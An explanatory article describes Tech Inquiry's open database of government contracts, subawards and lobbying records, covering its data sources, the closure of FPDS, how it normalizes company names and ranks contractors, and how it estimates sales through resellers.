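# Tech Inquiry's database of government contracts, subcontracts and lobbying records

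## What the database is and which records it holds

Tech Inquiry is a small US nonprofit that built a free, open-source search tool for government purchasing and lobbying records. Users can look up a company to see which agencies buy from it, which firms it subcontracts for, what it lobbies for and what journalists have written about it. The US records cover contractors of every kind, but the group focuses on technology companies that sell to military, police and intelligence agencies. Jack Poulson, a mathematician who had worked on recommendation systems at Google, founded the group in 2019. Tech Brew's *New report reveals details on controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and more* attributes his resignation from Google to the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. In 2021, volunteers did the group's work and individual donations paid for its servers.

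### From information requests to a search tool

The database began as a way around the Freedom of Information process, under which anyone may ask a US agency for its documents. Poulson had sent the Office of the Secretary of Defense many requests for contracts that tied Silicon Valley to the Defense Innovation Initiative, a Pentagon programme for modernizing its weapons and networks. Answers were slow, many never came, and officials blacked out much of what they released. Poulson also learned from the early correspondence that a requester needs to know the purchasing data before asking for a contract. He turned to studying hundreds of gigabytes of purchasing records, partly for their own sake and partly to aim later requests better, as he describes in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson 2020). One of the original requests, about the software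 firm Pivotal, took nearly a year, and the documents arrived ten days after that report came out.

Tech Inquiry released the first version of the tool with that report in July 2020, as a "procurement and lobbying explorer" for US records only. It had summary pages for more than 100,000 companies, lists of the largest vendors at more than 100 agencies, and a feature that suggested similar contractors. Poulson also added two databases from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, one on people who move between the Pentagon and its contractors and one on contractor misconduct.

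The public site never held all of the federal data, because a full copy would have needed more than 1.5 terabytes of disk, at about $500 a month, which the group could not afford. Poulson kept the complete raw data on a private workstation and loaded an extract into the site.

The second version, the Influence Explorer, followed in September 2021. It added payments to subcontractors and purchasing records from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance with the United States. Tech Inquiry put the code and data on GitLab, a site for sharing software. Tech Brew reported that the new database covered "tens of thousands" of organizations, fewer than the number of company summaries the year before. Neither figure comes with a definition of what was counted, so the two may not be comparable.

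By March 2023 the site had changed again. The links in Poulson (2023), *How Watchdogs are Silenced*, lead to "entity" pages instead of the "vendor" pages linked in 2021. The new term also fits the think tanks and charities that the database profiles. An undated fellowship profile, disruption.institute's *Research Fellows · Jack Poulson*, describes a larger database, with contracting records from more than 30 US-allied countries, a map interface and an archive of leaked diplomatic cables. The profile does not list the countries, and part of it describes plans, such as a purchasing feed for every US embassy and federal prison, so only the four foreign countries from 2021 can be named with confidence.

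Poulson presented the 2021 report as the first of two. The second was to explain how the tool imports and links its records, but it does not appear to have been published. The fullest account of the methods is therefore still the 2020 report, which describes an earlier and smaller system.

### The records and the questions they answer

Most of the US material comes from the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's original record of contract awards. An award here means one published record of a contract, an order under it, or a change to it. FPDS released between 10,000 and 100,000 awards a day through the ATOM feed, a data feed that anyone's software could read. The official *ATOM Feed FAQ* confirms that users needed no account.

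Poulson uses the example of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract awarded to Microsoft in October 2019. The record lists the contract number, the date of signature, the dollar values, the office that signed the contract, the office that wanted the work, a one-sentence description, Microsoft's address and telephone number, and the number of bids (seven). Records like this one show who sells what to which agency, since when, and against how much competition.

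The description field is important because many technology companies sell through resellers, and the product's name there may be the only sign of who made it. A journalist at 404 Media, quoted in beSpacific's *The Government Just Made it Harder to See What Spy Tech*, gives the example of searching FPDS for "Clearview AI" and finding both the facial recognition company's own contracts and those of larger contractors that resold its software.

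The database also includes reported subawards, which are payments to other firms by a prime contractor, the company that holds a contract directly with the government. USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, publishes these payments, but the FPDS feed does not include them. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) gives the example of smileML, an emotion-recognition company. US Special Operations Command had committed about $1.6 million to a subsidiary of the arms maker BAE Systems for "autonomy enabled" surveillance, and $235,000 of subawards under that contract went to smileML. No prime contract description mentioned smileML's role, so the 2020 version of the tool would have missed the connection. Poulson found subawards to be by far the best source of leads, because a list of the firms working on a contract, with a line about each firm's task, can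 reveal the purpose of a project that the main record describes vaguely.

What a company wants from the government is a matter for lobbying records, and the tool includes three kinds of US filing:

- Registrations (form LD-1) name a lobbyist's new client. Lobbyists who used to hold certain government jobs must disclose them, as ProPublica's *Lobbying Registrations* explains.
- Activity reports (LD-2), due every quarter, give the issues, the lobbyists, the sums, and the agencies or houses of Congress they approached.
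- Contribution reports (LD-203), due twice a year, list political donations by lobbyists and the organizations that employ them.

Google is an example of why lobbying records belong next to contracts. In 2020 it had very little direct federal business but did a great deal of registered lobbying, so a search of contract awards alone would have made it look almost absent from Washington.

Foreign procurement notices, such as those on the Australian government's AusTender site, show whether a company that sells to the Pentagon also sells to US allies. The official records have no common company identifier across countries, so someone at Tech Inquiry has to decide whether an American vendor and an Australian one are the same company and, if so, give them one identifier by hand.

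The last group of records has no official source. Poulson and his volunteers recorded subsidiaries, partnerships, venture investments, the funders of nonprofits and citations of investigative journalism, and gave some of the links a numerical weight. The tool also uses the ownership lists in its company totals and rankings. Readers should treat these entries differently from records such as awards, which government offices file, because curators chose what to include.

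Much of the US material is also on USAspending.gov, the free official site, though finding it takes patience. Andrew Zuker, who co-wrote a guide to spending data for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that site slow but valued its charts and its permanent page for each contract, which FPDS lacked. Tech Inquiry mainly adds connections between records. It gathers a company's subsidiaries and misspelled names on one page, and puts lobbying, foreign sales and press reports beside the contracts. By taking awards directly from the FPDS feed, it also avoided a delay of a day or more and included a class of military agreement that USAspending.gov leaves out.

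### What the US sources omit or delay

That class is the Other Transaction Agreement, or OTA, which an agency makes outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the usual rules for federal purchases. NASA used OTAs during the space race to buy parts from small suppliers. The Pentagon now relies on them for much of its AI work, and a 2016 defence law helped it extend their use from prototypes to large-scale production. The best-known example is Microsoft's contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality goggles, worth up to $22.3 billion. Poulson (2025) points out in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* that this contract is missing from USAspending.gov only because it is an OTA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in November 2023 that the gap would last until Congress added OTAs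 to the awards that agencies must report there.

Smaller agreements can go almost entirely unnoticed. In spring 2026, Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reported a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" that he had seen discussed only in a procurement company's LinkedIn post. He attributed the lack of attention partly to the rules on OTAs. The contract was worth more than the $2 million the Pentagon had so far committed under OpenAI's much-publicized "$200 million" agreement.

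Classified contracts are absent from every public source. The CIA's cloud-computing award to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Google in late 2020, with a ceiling in the billions of dollars, is known only from press reports. A $10 billion award from the National Security Agency (NSA) to Amazon became public in 2021 because Microsoft formally protested it. Tech Inquiry's press citations are meant to fill some of this gap, but they are limited to what reporters have already found.

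Intelligence agencies have withheld unclassified contracts too. *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency and two other agencies obtained a waiver from reporting to FPDS for fiscal years 2007 and 2008, renewable each year. It is unclear whether the waiver is still in effect. It cannot have covered all Defense Intelligence Agency awards in later years, since Poulson's data for 2016 to 2020 includes some. Many of those were listed under the general heading of the Department of Defense, and he could identify NSA awards only by the name of the requesting office.

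Pentagon awards also become public only 90 days after signature, though users inside the department can see them sooner. According to the *Contract Awards API* documentation from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs FPDS, the delay does not apply if a civilian agency funded or signed the contract. A military purchase that the Pentagon makes through GSA can therefore appear immediately.

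The official records also contain errors. Contract officers upload records late or incompletely, and corrections can come years after signature. Poulson cites a 2017 GAO finding that less than one percent of awards were fully consistent. The problem is worse for reported subawards, because outsiders have inserted false ones, and any tool that copies the official record copies those too. The security researcher Ronald Lovelace planted two $1 subawards to OpenAI to demonstrate the flaw and reported it to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025. The entries were still in official databases the following spring. Some years earlier, Poulson had found a supposed $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, with a homeless shelter named in the description. The government later removed it.

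### The closure of FPDS

Anonymous access to FPDS first failed in late January 2025. Poulson noticed that OTAs from the Pentagon's AI office no longer opened, and called the help desk to report a bug. Two representatives told him the change was deliberate. Viewing a contract's details now required a Login.gov account, with a name and address, and consent to monitoring. Anonymous access returned on the morning of 28 January, after he had published the story. GSA had given no explanation by then.

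The lasting change came a year later. On 9 February, GSA announced in *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) that contract searches would move to SAM.gov, its site for companies that do business with the government, and that users would need an account. GSA said the data would remain available on USAspending.gov for anyone who didn't want to create one. That is wrong for OTAs, which USAspending.gov has never included. GSA also said that all FPDS data was now in SAM.gov, but its own transition page, *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, lists a group of NASA awards that had not moved.

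| | FPDS.gov, before the closure | USAspending.gov | SAM.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract awards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OTAs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reported subawards | No | Yes | Yes, in a separate search |
| Account needed to search | No, except briefly in January 2025 | No | Yes |

The closure affected people who searched by hand, but the data feed that software used kept running, and Poulson found it still working in spring 2026. GSA had already named the feed's successor, an interface on SAM.gov that requires a personal key. Members of the public with no formal role on the site can make 10 requests a day, and those with a role can make 1,000. Each request returns at most 100 records, so ten requests return at most 1,000, a small fraction of what FPDS published on a normal day. An importer that pages through results as Tech Inquiry's did would fall behind immediately at that rate.

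Poulson objected to these limits, which are tight but workable. The same interface will prepare a bulk file of up to a million records in response to one request, and a second request downloads it, so even a ten-request key could keep up. The difficulty is rewriting the importer. GSA's *FPDS Atom Feed vs SAM Contract API* (2025) lists dozens of renamed fields and the removal of the dedicated search by contract description, although a general text search remains. Unlike Pentagon users, public users also do not receive the names of a vendor's immediate and domestic parent companies, so hand-made ownership lists are still needed.

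It is unclear whether the old feed has closed, as no confirmation has turned up. The February bulletin gave "this coming summer" as the time of its retirement. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), a notice that GSA last updated on 11 August, still listed the retirement as due "later in FY 2026", a fiscal year that ended on 30 September. That is weak evidence that the feed was still running in August, because the notice had carried the same wording since February.

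It is also unclear whether Poulson had moved Tech Inquiry's importer to the new interface by late 2026, or how recent the newest awards on the site's public pages were then. One of the few dated signs of work on the code is a February 2023 proposal, in Tech Inquiry's *Merge requests*, to add logo uploads. Poulson could have changed the code many times since without leaving an entry there.

If the feed has closed and nobody has rewritten the importer, the tool's records of US awards stop at some point in 2026. Lobbying filings, reported subawards and foreign notices come from other sources and could keep updating, which would make the gap easy to miss. The gap would be worst for OTAs, since USAspending.gov offers no substitute for them. If a company page shows no recent Pentagon contracts, a user can check whether records are missing by looking up a few of the largest contractors, which receive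 awards constantly, and seeing when theirs end.

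## How the database identifies companies and agencies and ranks them

Purchasing records need a good deal of cleaning before anyone can add them up. One vendor may appear under several spellings, its subsidiaries under other names, and the buyer under a heading as broad as "Defense". The JEDI record that Poulson used as an example is fairly tidy. These are its main fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
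| Contract number | HQ0034-20-D-0001 |
| Date signed | 25 October 2019 |
| Contracting office | Washington Headquarters Services |
| Requesting agency | Department of Defense |
| Requesting office | DOD CIO |
| Vendor | Microsoft Corporation |
| Vendor's DUNS number | 081466849 |
| Obligated value | $0 |
| Potential value | $10 billion |

In the contract number, HQ0034 is the code of the office that signed, 20 is the fiscal year, and D marks an umbrella contract, under which the agency places orders later. The obligated value is zero because Microsoft had won the right to receive orders, but this record contains none.

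### Company names and owners

The DUNS number is a nine-digit company identifier from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, and in 2020 every federal contractor had one. Poulson avoided relying on it, partly because it was inaccurate. Companies merge and split faster than Dun & Bradstreet updates its numbers, so some firms have several numbers and some numbers cover more than one firm. The numbers were also proprietary, and publishing them in bulk risked a dispute over intellectual property.

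The government had the same trouble. According to GAO's *Government Is Analyzing Alternatives for Contractor Identification Numbers* (2012), GSA's yearly bill for DUNS services had grown from about $1 million in 2002 to about $19 million, and the contract restricted what agencies could do with the data. Outsiders could not get the numbers through Freedom of Information requests, so they could not easily check them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) noted that the restrictions had hampered even the Pentagon's analysis of how its contractors were related.

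GSA replaced DUNS with a government-issued Unique Entity ID on 4 April 2022 (GSA, 2022), so newer records no longer depend on a private supplier. The new ID does not connect a company to its subsidiaries, since each registered entity has its own ID.

Tech Inquiry identifies each company by one chosen spelling of its name, in lower case, sometimes with the state of incorporation added. A hand-made list of rules converts other spellings to the chosen one, a step called name normalization. The JEDI record spelled Microsoft's name correctly, but other records had "microsoftcorporation" and "microsoft corporation sitz in redmond corporation" (*Sitz* is German for a company's registered seat). In 2020 the list held more than 9,000 rules.

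Spelling cannot distinguish two companies that have used the same name. In September 2013 the defence contractor SAIC renamed itself Leidos and spun off a company that took the name SAIC, according to the new SAIC's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors. "SAIC" in a purchasing record can therefore mean either company. The contract's date is not enough to tell which, because the new SAIC took over contracts that the old one had signed. Poulson went back to the DUNS numbers, using rules that apply to a name only when it appears with a particular number. Telling SAIC from Leidos took more than 60 of these pairings.

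Poulson's account of the split wrongly describes the spun-off company as SAIC's old national security unit. SAIC (2013) told investors that national security would make up about 70% of Leidos, while the spun-off firm took technical services and information technology. The rules still work because they depend only on names and numbers, but a reader who relied on the description might look for the intelligence contracts under the wrong company.

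The list of who owns whom had more than 5,000 links in 2020. It allows a company to have several parents, as joint ventures do, whereas the DUNS data gave one at most. An "exclusive" total counts only awards to the named company, while an "inclusive" total uses the links to add awards to its subsidiaries. For example, the inclusive total for Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) counts awards to the supercomputer maker Cray, which HPE bought in 2019. The 2020 rankings use inclusive totals. Poulson does not explain how a joint venture's awards are shared among its parents. If each parent is credited with the full amount, adding several companies' totals would count some money twice.

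In 2015 Hewlett-Packard split into HP Inc., which makes personal computers, and HPE, which sells technology to businesses. HPE then spun off its services arm, which merged with another firm to form DXC Technology, and DXC spun off its public-sector business, which became Perspecta. None of HP, HPE and Perspecta owned either of the others, so Poulson treated them as affiliates and did not add their awards together. He ranked them separately at each agency and gave the group the best of the three ranks. Perspecta had the best rank at almost every agency, so a high rank for "Hewlett Packard" in the 2020 report is usually Perspecta's.

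### The agency behind "Defense"

The JEDI award listed its requesting agency only as "DEPT OF DEFENSE", which Tech Inquiry's software would normally file under "Defense". But the requesting office was "DOD CIO", the Pentagon's chief information officer, so a special rule for that combination of agency and office moved the award to "Defense: OCIO". Tech Inquiry had more than 650 agency rules in 2020.

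Poulson used the office field in the same way to identify awards from the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. For the Defense Intelligence Agency, the clue was often an office in the Defense Attaché System, which posts military officers to embassies. He found such cases by reading a list of every agency and office pairing in the data. If the office name is vague too, the award stays under "Defense", so the totals for these agencies are probably too low.

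One contract can also count at more than one agency. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, requested a $100 million award to the weapons company Anduril, but the Air Force signed it. The award raised Anduril's rank much more at DARPA, which has a far smaller budget. The agency listed for a contract can change too. The JEDI request was first listed under the chief information officer, but later records list it under the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks. This change had a large effect on Microsoft's rank at DISA.

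### Three values and one rank

FPDS gives three values for a contract. The obligated value is the money legally committed. The current value includes the options that the agency has exercised so far, and the potential value assumes that it will exercise them all. When the data is consistent, the running totals satisfy

obligated ≤ current ≤ potential.

The totals have to include later changes and orders, because the first record can be misleading by itself. One order under JEDI, which the 2020 report calls a "subaward", was for $1 million by all three measures. This matches the minimum that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, said the winner was guaranteed over the first two years. The final total could have fallen almost anywhere between that minimum and the $10 billion ceiling. A few contracts that the Pentagon ran through GSA had obligated and current values of zero and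 a potential value of almost exactly $1 trillion.

Poulson considered it a serious mistake to pick any one of the three as representative. He sorted each agency's vendors by each value in turn and kept the company's best placing, which he called its influence rank:

influence rank = min(rank by obligated, rank by current, rank by potential)

At Customs and Border Protection, for example, IBM was 2nd by obligated value, 3rd by current value and 19th by potential value, so its influence rank was 2nd.

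Ranking companies within an agency is more reliable than comparing dollars when the agency habitually sets its ceilings too high, because every vendor's potential value goes up and the order may still be about right. But ranking doesn't correct for a single inflated record, and keeping the best of a company's three placings makes this problem worse, because one inflated value is enough to raise its rank. The rule also allows three companies to tie for first at the same agency, one by each measure, and as many as 30 to be in its "top ten".

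A single contract can greatly affect a company's rank. Microsoft ranked second at DISA, behind Leidos, and Poulson pointed out that this was entirely due to JEDI's $10 billion potential value. A year later, the Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* announced that the Pentagon had cancelled the contract. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled* reported that Microsoft kept only the guaranteed $1 million. Its rank therefore greatly overstated what DISA paid it.

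It was less wrong about Microsoft's overall standing at the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government counted about $1.5 billion in defence contracts for Microsoft products in fiscal 2020, including sales through other firms. An analyst quoted in the same article thought much of JEDI's value to Microsoft came from showing large customers that they could trust its cloud service. So there is a case for giving a contract's ceiling some weight in the ranking, but little case for letting it decide the rank alone.

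JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), would cause a different problem when companies are ranked by potential value. In 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each received a contract with a $9 billion ceiling and nothing obligated at the start, according to the trade site HSToday. The $9 billion was also the combined limit for all four, so adding up the separate ceilings would give $36 billion, which the Pentagon never planned to spend. The four companies tie by potential value, but by September 2026 Amazon had received $564 million of about $1 billion in orders and Microsoft $291 million, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Since $10 billion was enough for second place at DISA in 2020, a $9 billion ceiling would probably have put all four near the top, including Google and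 Oracle, which together received only 17% of the orders.

Sometimes the record omits the ceiling, as it does for OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, publicized at $200 million. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives that figure. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, lists a potential value of only $1,999,999, a dollar more than the Pentagon obligated at signing, even after an update in March 2026. The $200 million appears in HigherGov's copy only in the text of the Pentagon's announcement. Taking the best of three ranks cannot correct for this, because all three values are about $2 million. A ranking built from the record would treat the agreement as a hundredth of its publicized size.

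### The direct-contract rankings of 2020

Poulson applied the rule to awards signed or changed between the start of 2016 and 4 July 2020, at 26 military, law enforcement and civilian agencies. The first set of rankings covered only direct contracts and compared the companies with vendors of every kind, including arms makers and builders.

The Hewlett Packard group ranked highest among the technology companies, placing in the top ten at 8 of the 26 agencies. The consulting firms Accenture and Deloitte outranked nearly every technology company except Hewlett Packard and IBM. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, ranked first at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate. Poulson treated MITRE as a benchmark because it exists to work for the government.

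Palantir and Anduril, which are much better known as military contractors, ranked well below these firms at most agencies. Palantir's highest ranking was at US Special Operations Command. At the FBI, it was in the top 50, along with Verizon, while Perspecta and IBM were in the top 25.

Among Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, only Microsoft looked like a significant defence contractor, largely because only direct contracts were counted. Amazon sold most of its cloud services to these agencies through resellers, so Poulson estimated pass-through sales separately.

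The figures for secretive agencies are less reliable. In a combined ranking for the NSA and US Cyber Command, Accenture was 3rd and Johns Hopkins University, which has a large military research laboratory, was 5th. Dell and AT&T, both known NSA contractors, were only 28th and 70th. Few awards from either agency are public, so the order may depend more on which contracts the agencies publish than on which companies they rely on.

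### Whether a sales rank measures influence

Poulson calls the ranks "proxies for influence/impact", and elsewhere specifies that the influence is financial. This is reasonable up to a point, because an agency that buys heavily from one company may find that company hard to replace, and the company's rank among the agency's vendors indicates this better than a dollar figure does.

But a large contract doesn't show who has power over whom. A company that gets most of its income from one agency may have little choice but to do as the agency asks. Poulson acknowledged that it was also unclear how to count sales of standard hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Apple.

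Companies can also have influence without selling much, so "best sales rank" would be a more accurate name for what Poulson calculated. Google had few direct contracts in 2020, yet its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed agreements under which they were to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting advanced AI, according to contract documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI's contract was recorded at $2 million, which would place it very low in a ranking by value.

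### Finding similar contractors

The rankings are useful to someone who already has an agency or company in mind. The lists of similar contractors on the 2020 site helped users find companies they might not have heard of, which was the original reason for copying the federal data. Poulson wanted to know which companies have contracts like Palantir's, and whether the descriptions and agency names in the records were enough to identify them. After using the tool for a while, he found that simpler questions, such as which names a company goes by, usually mattered more.

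The method, which is standard in recommendation systems, starts by counting how often items appear together in the same award. The items are vendors, the agencies that sign or request contracts, and words from the award descriptions. A large table, A, holds a score for each pair of items. When two words appear in the same description, their score rises more the closer together they are. For any other pair, such as a vendor and an agency, the score rises by a fixed amount. The method then replaces each total x with log(x + 1), so the thousandth joint appearance adds much less than the first.

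Poulson limited the table to 225,000 rows and 325,000 columns, which still makes about 73 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. The next step is to compress it:

A ≈ XYᵀ

X has a list of 150 numbers for each row of A, and Y has one for each column. The estimate for a cell comes from multiplying its row's list by its column's list, number by number, and adding the results. Because 150 numbers are far too few to store a whole row exactly, items that appear alongside similar items end up with similar lists. Two forensics firms can have similar lists without sharing an award if the same agencies buy from both and describe the purchases in the same words.

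The software chooses X and Y to make the following quantity small:

‖√W ∘ (A − XYᵀ)‖² + λ(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²)

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, and ∘ means multiplying cell by cell. The first part is therefore the total squared error of the estimates, with W setting how much each error counts. Within a column, an error on a pair that never appears together counts 1% as much as an error on a pair that does, since two items may be missing from each other's awards by chance. W also weights the columns, using a method similar to the formulas search engines use to give less weight to very common words. The second part, with λ = 0.01, discourages large numbers in X and Y, which helps keep the model from fitting noise.

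Finding the best X and Y together is hard, but with one fixed, finding the other is a routine least-squares calculation. The software alternates between solving for X and solving for Y for ten rounds, which gives a good approximation, though not necessarily the best one.

It then compares companies by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, however large the numbers are. Suppose each company had 2 numbers instead of 150, and P had (3, 1), Q had (6, 2) and R had (1, 3). Q's numbers are twice P's, so their similarity is 1. The similarity of P and R is (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, so Q is P's nearer neighbour. The site listed the 20 to 30 nearest neighbours for each vendor.

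The five companies nearest to Cellebrite Inc., whose tools extract data from phones, were its parent company, Cellebrite DI, followed by Grayshift, Pen-Link, Avail Forensics and Berla. The model selected them from more than 130,000 companies, and Poulson noted that the other four were also forensics firms. This may have been an easy case, since the market is narrow and purchases in it probably have distinctive descriptions.

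Palantir's list is harder to judge, because it contained no obvious rivals and Poulson did not assess it. The companies on it were XFinion, Ardent Management Consulting, VIRE Consulting, iWorks and Alethix. The model finds companies with similar contracts, and these may not make similar products. Microsoft's nearest neighbour was Four Inc., and its top five included no other technology giant.

Poulson judged the lists by looking at them and claimed only that they often contain companies working in similar areas. He reported no benchmark, so there is no error rate for the other 130,000 or so vendors. He could have built a rough benchmark from the ownership list, which has more than 5,000 known parent links, by counting how often a subsidiary's parent appeared among its nearest neighbours, as Cellebrite's did. This would test only whether the model can find companies related by ownership, and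 investigators are usually looking for a company's competitors.

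## What counts as a subcontract

Rankings based on direct contracts miss much of what technology companies sell to the government, because the money often goes to another firm first. Tech Inquiry has tried to count these indirect sales in two ways. It has used "subcontract" and "subaward" loosely, for three different arrangements, one of which involves no second company.

### Orders, resellers and reported subawards

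Poulson called the $1 million order under JEDI a "subaward" because its record refers to the main contract's number. But Microsoft both held the contract and received the order, so the order was not a subcontract.

A reseller's award involves two companies, but only the reseller has a contract with the government. *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021) gives the example of Four Points Technology, which sold more than $57 million of Amazon's cloud computing to Customs and Border Protection. The 2020 report calls awards like this "subcontracts", and the press repeated the term.

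One reported subaward is the roughly $280,000 that a joint venture led by the defence contractor ManTech paid Ghost Robotics in August 2019 for a pilot programme with its Vision 60 robot dog.

| | Order | Reseller's award | Reported subaward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays whom | The agency pays the holder of the umbrella contract | The agency pays the reseller | The prime contractor pays another firm |
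| Who files the record | A contract officer | A contract officer | The prime contractor |
| Where it appears | FPDS | FPDS | USAspending.gov |
| Amount reaching the other firm | No other firm | Unknown, so Tech Inquiry estimates it | In the report |

The same money can appear in more than one of these columns. A reseller may receive an order under an umbrella contract and then report its payment to the product's maker as a subaward. Adding an estimate for the resale to the reported payment would count the sale twice.

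### Estimating sales through resellers

The 2020 report dealt with resellers by estimating how much of their money reached the companies whose products they sold. Poulson describes five steps:

1. Search award descriptions for the company's name and main products.
2. Read the results and remove the false matches by hand.
3. Collect every record in the same series as each remaining award, and give each record a percentage, the estimated share that reaches the company.
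4. Multiply the award's three values by that percentage and add the results to the company's direct totals.
5. Rank the agency's vendors again.

The third step is needed because a later change to a contract can add money without repeating the product's name. In practice he did the reading, the percentages and the sums in one pass, starting with the largest awards.

Suppose that a software company has a few direct awards at an agency, and that a reseller holds a larger award for its software. With a pass-through estimate of 80%, the calculation would be:

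| | Obligated | Current | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's direct awards | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Reseller's award | $10 million | $12 million | $40 million |
| 80% of the reseller's award | $8 million | $9.6 million | $32 million |
| Company's new total | $10 million | $11.6 million | $35 million |

If the reseller has $15 million in total obligations at the agency, and two other vendors have $9 million and $5 million, the software company rises from fourth to second by obligated value. With an estimate of 50%, its total would be $7 million and it would rank third.

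The result can depend heavily on the percentage, which is the weakest part of the method. Federal records do not include a reseller's margin. Poulson describes his estimates as conservative but gives no rule for choosing them. He did publish the annotated lists, so others can check his estimate for each award.

He also seems to have left the resellers' own totals unchanged. Dell was one of the main resellers of Microsoft products, but it moved by no more than two places in any agency's ranking when he added these sales to Microsoft's total. The same dollar can therefore count for both companies, which does little harm in a ranking but would inflate any sum across companies.

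The search covered the same 26 agencies as the direct rankings and ran to 20 June 2020. These are the results for six of the companies:

| Company | Search terms | Awards kept | Main resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "microsoft", "azure", "windows licenses", "windows server" | 6,860 (443 for cloud) | Dell, CDW, Insight Enterprises, Minburn Technology Group |
| Amazon | "amazon", "aws", "govcloud" | 477 | Four Points Technology, JHC Technology, ECS Federal |
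| Google | "google" | 384 | Daston, DLT Solutions, Eyak Technology, Dnutch Associates |
| NVIDIA | "nvidia", "tesla" | 163 | General Dynamics Mission Systems, Iron Bow, FCN, DH Technologies |
| Palantir | "palantir", "gotham" | 26 | i3 Federal, Pat V. Mack, Sava Workforce Solutions, Affigent |
| Anduril | "anduril" | 0 | None |

These counts include changes to existing contracts, so Microsoft's 6,860 awards are not 6,860 separate deals. A small share of the awards only mention the company. Poulson gave those a percentage of zero but kept them in the lists to show that a keyword search is not enough. The awards are prime contracts that other firms held with the government, not reported subcontracts. Poulson confirmed this a year later, when he wrote that the earlier report had "focused entirely on prime awards".

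The number of awards is also a poor guide to their effect. Amazon's position changed the most, even though Microsoft had 14 times as many awards, because almost all of Amazon's cloud sales to the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Pentagon went through resellers. When only direct contracts were counted, Amazon appeared at 15 of the 26 agencies and never ranked above 730th. When the estimates were included, it appeared at 21 agencies and ranked 7th at one of them.

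Microsoft also rose, from 33rd to 8th at the Justice Department's Offices, Boards and Divisions, which runs a training programme for foreign police, and from 1,463rd to 19th at another agency. Google entered the FBI's top 500 by supplying Google Apps for Government. Palantir's ranks changed little, and Anduril's did not change.

Poulson made no resale estimates for Hewlett Packard, IBM, Dell, Accenture, Deloitte, AT&T, Verizon, Apple, Cisco, Oracle or Intel, because reading the awards took too long. He argued that counting resale could only strengthen the position of companies already near the top, such as IBM and Dell, and that Apple, Cisco, Oracle and Intel were the most likely to change position significantly. The combined ranking counts resale for Amazon but not for Oracle, so it does not compare the two fairly.

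A keyword search also misses awards whose descriptions lack the chosen words. An award for "Office 365 subscriptions" matches none of the four Microsoft terms, and one for "cloud services" would not match any company's terms. The search cannot find a firm that appears only in a prime contractor's own reports, which is why it found nothing for Anduril.

### What reported subawards added

When Poulson added subawards from USAspending.gov in 2021, he found that Anduril had received $1.8 million from the ManTech joint venture in November 2018. Palantir had received $24.2 million from the contractor ECS Federal in December 2018 and another $72.5 million a year later. All three payments fell within the period of the 2020 rankings. ECS Federal is not among the main resellers he had listed for Palantir. His earlier finding that subcontracts made little difference to Palantir and Anduril therefore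 applies only to resale.

The ManTech contract was for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, and Anduril's share was for deploying and evaluating "Artificial Intelligence Hardware". Another subcontractor, Pratt & Miller, received about $1 million to transport and repair the EMAV, a robotic vehicle that can carry a machine gun and a missile launcher. Poulson thought it was notable that both companies worked under the same contract, but wrote that he did not have enough evidence to conclude that Anduril had worked on the vehicle. Pratt & Miller's payments also began 16 months after Anduril's, which is another reason for caution.

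A shared prime contract shows that the same contractor paid two firms under the same agreement, but the firms may never have worked together or even known about each other. Poulson had much better evidence connecting Google and Anduril in a statement of work he obtained through a Freedom of Information request. The statement committed the reseller Thundercat Technology to using Google's AI on thermal images from Anduril's border surveillance towers.

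This distinction matters for his findings on location-data brokers, which sell records of where people's phones have been. One of them, X-Mode Social, had taken data from a Muslim prayer app without users' consent. It received $200,000 in 2019 and 2020 from Systems & Technology Research, a contractor for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Under the same contract, C4ADS, a research nonprofit that had worked with The New York Times and BuzzFeed News, received $250,000 in October 2020 for "Bulk Datasets".

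C4ADS told Poulson that it was unfamiliar with X-Mode and had never done business with it, and Poulson wrote that he was not alleging a direct relationship. X-Mode had by then become Outlogic. An executive at its parent company said that Outlogic was not a subcontractor and that the contract had ended about a year before, which indirectly confirmed the earlier work. The record is useful even if the two organizations had no link, because readers of C4ADS's research may want to know that C4ADS also sold data for an intelligence agency's project.

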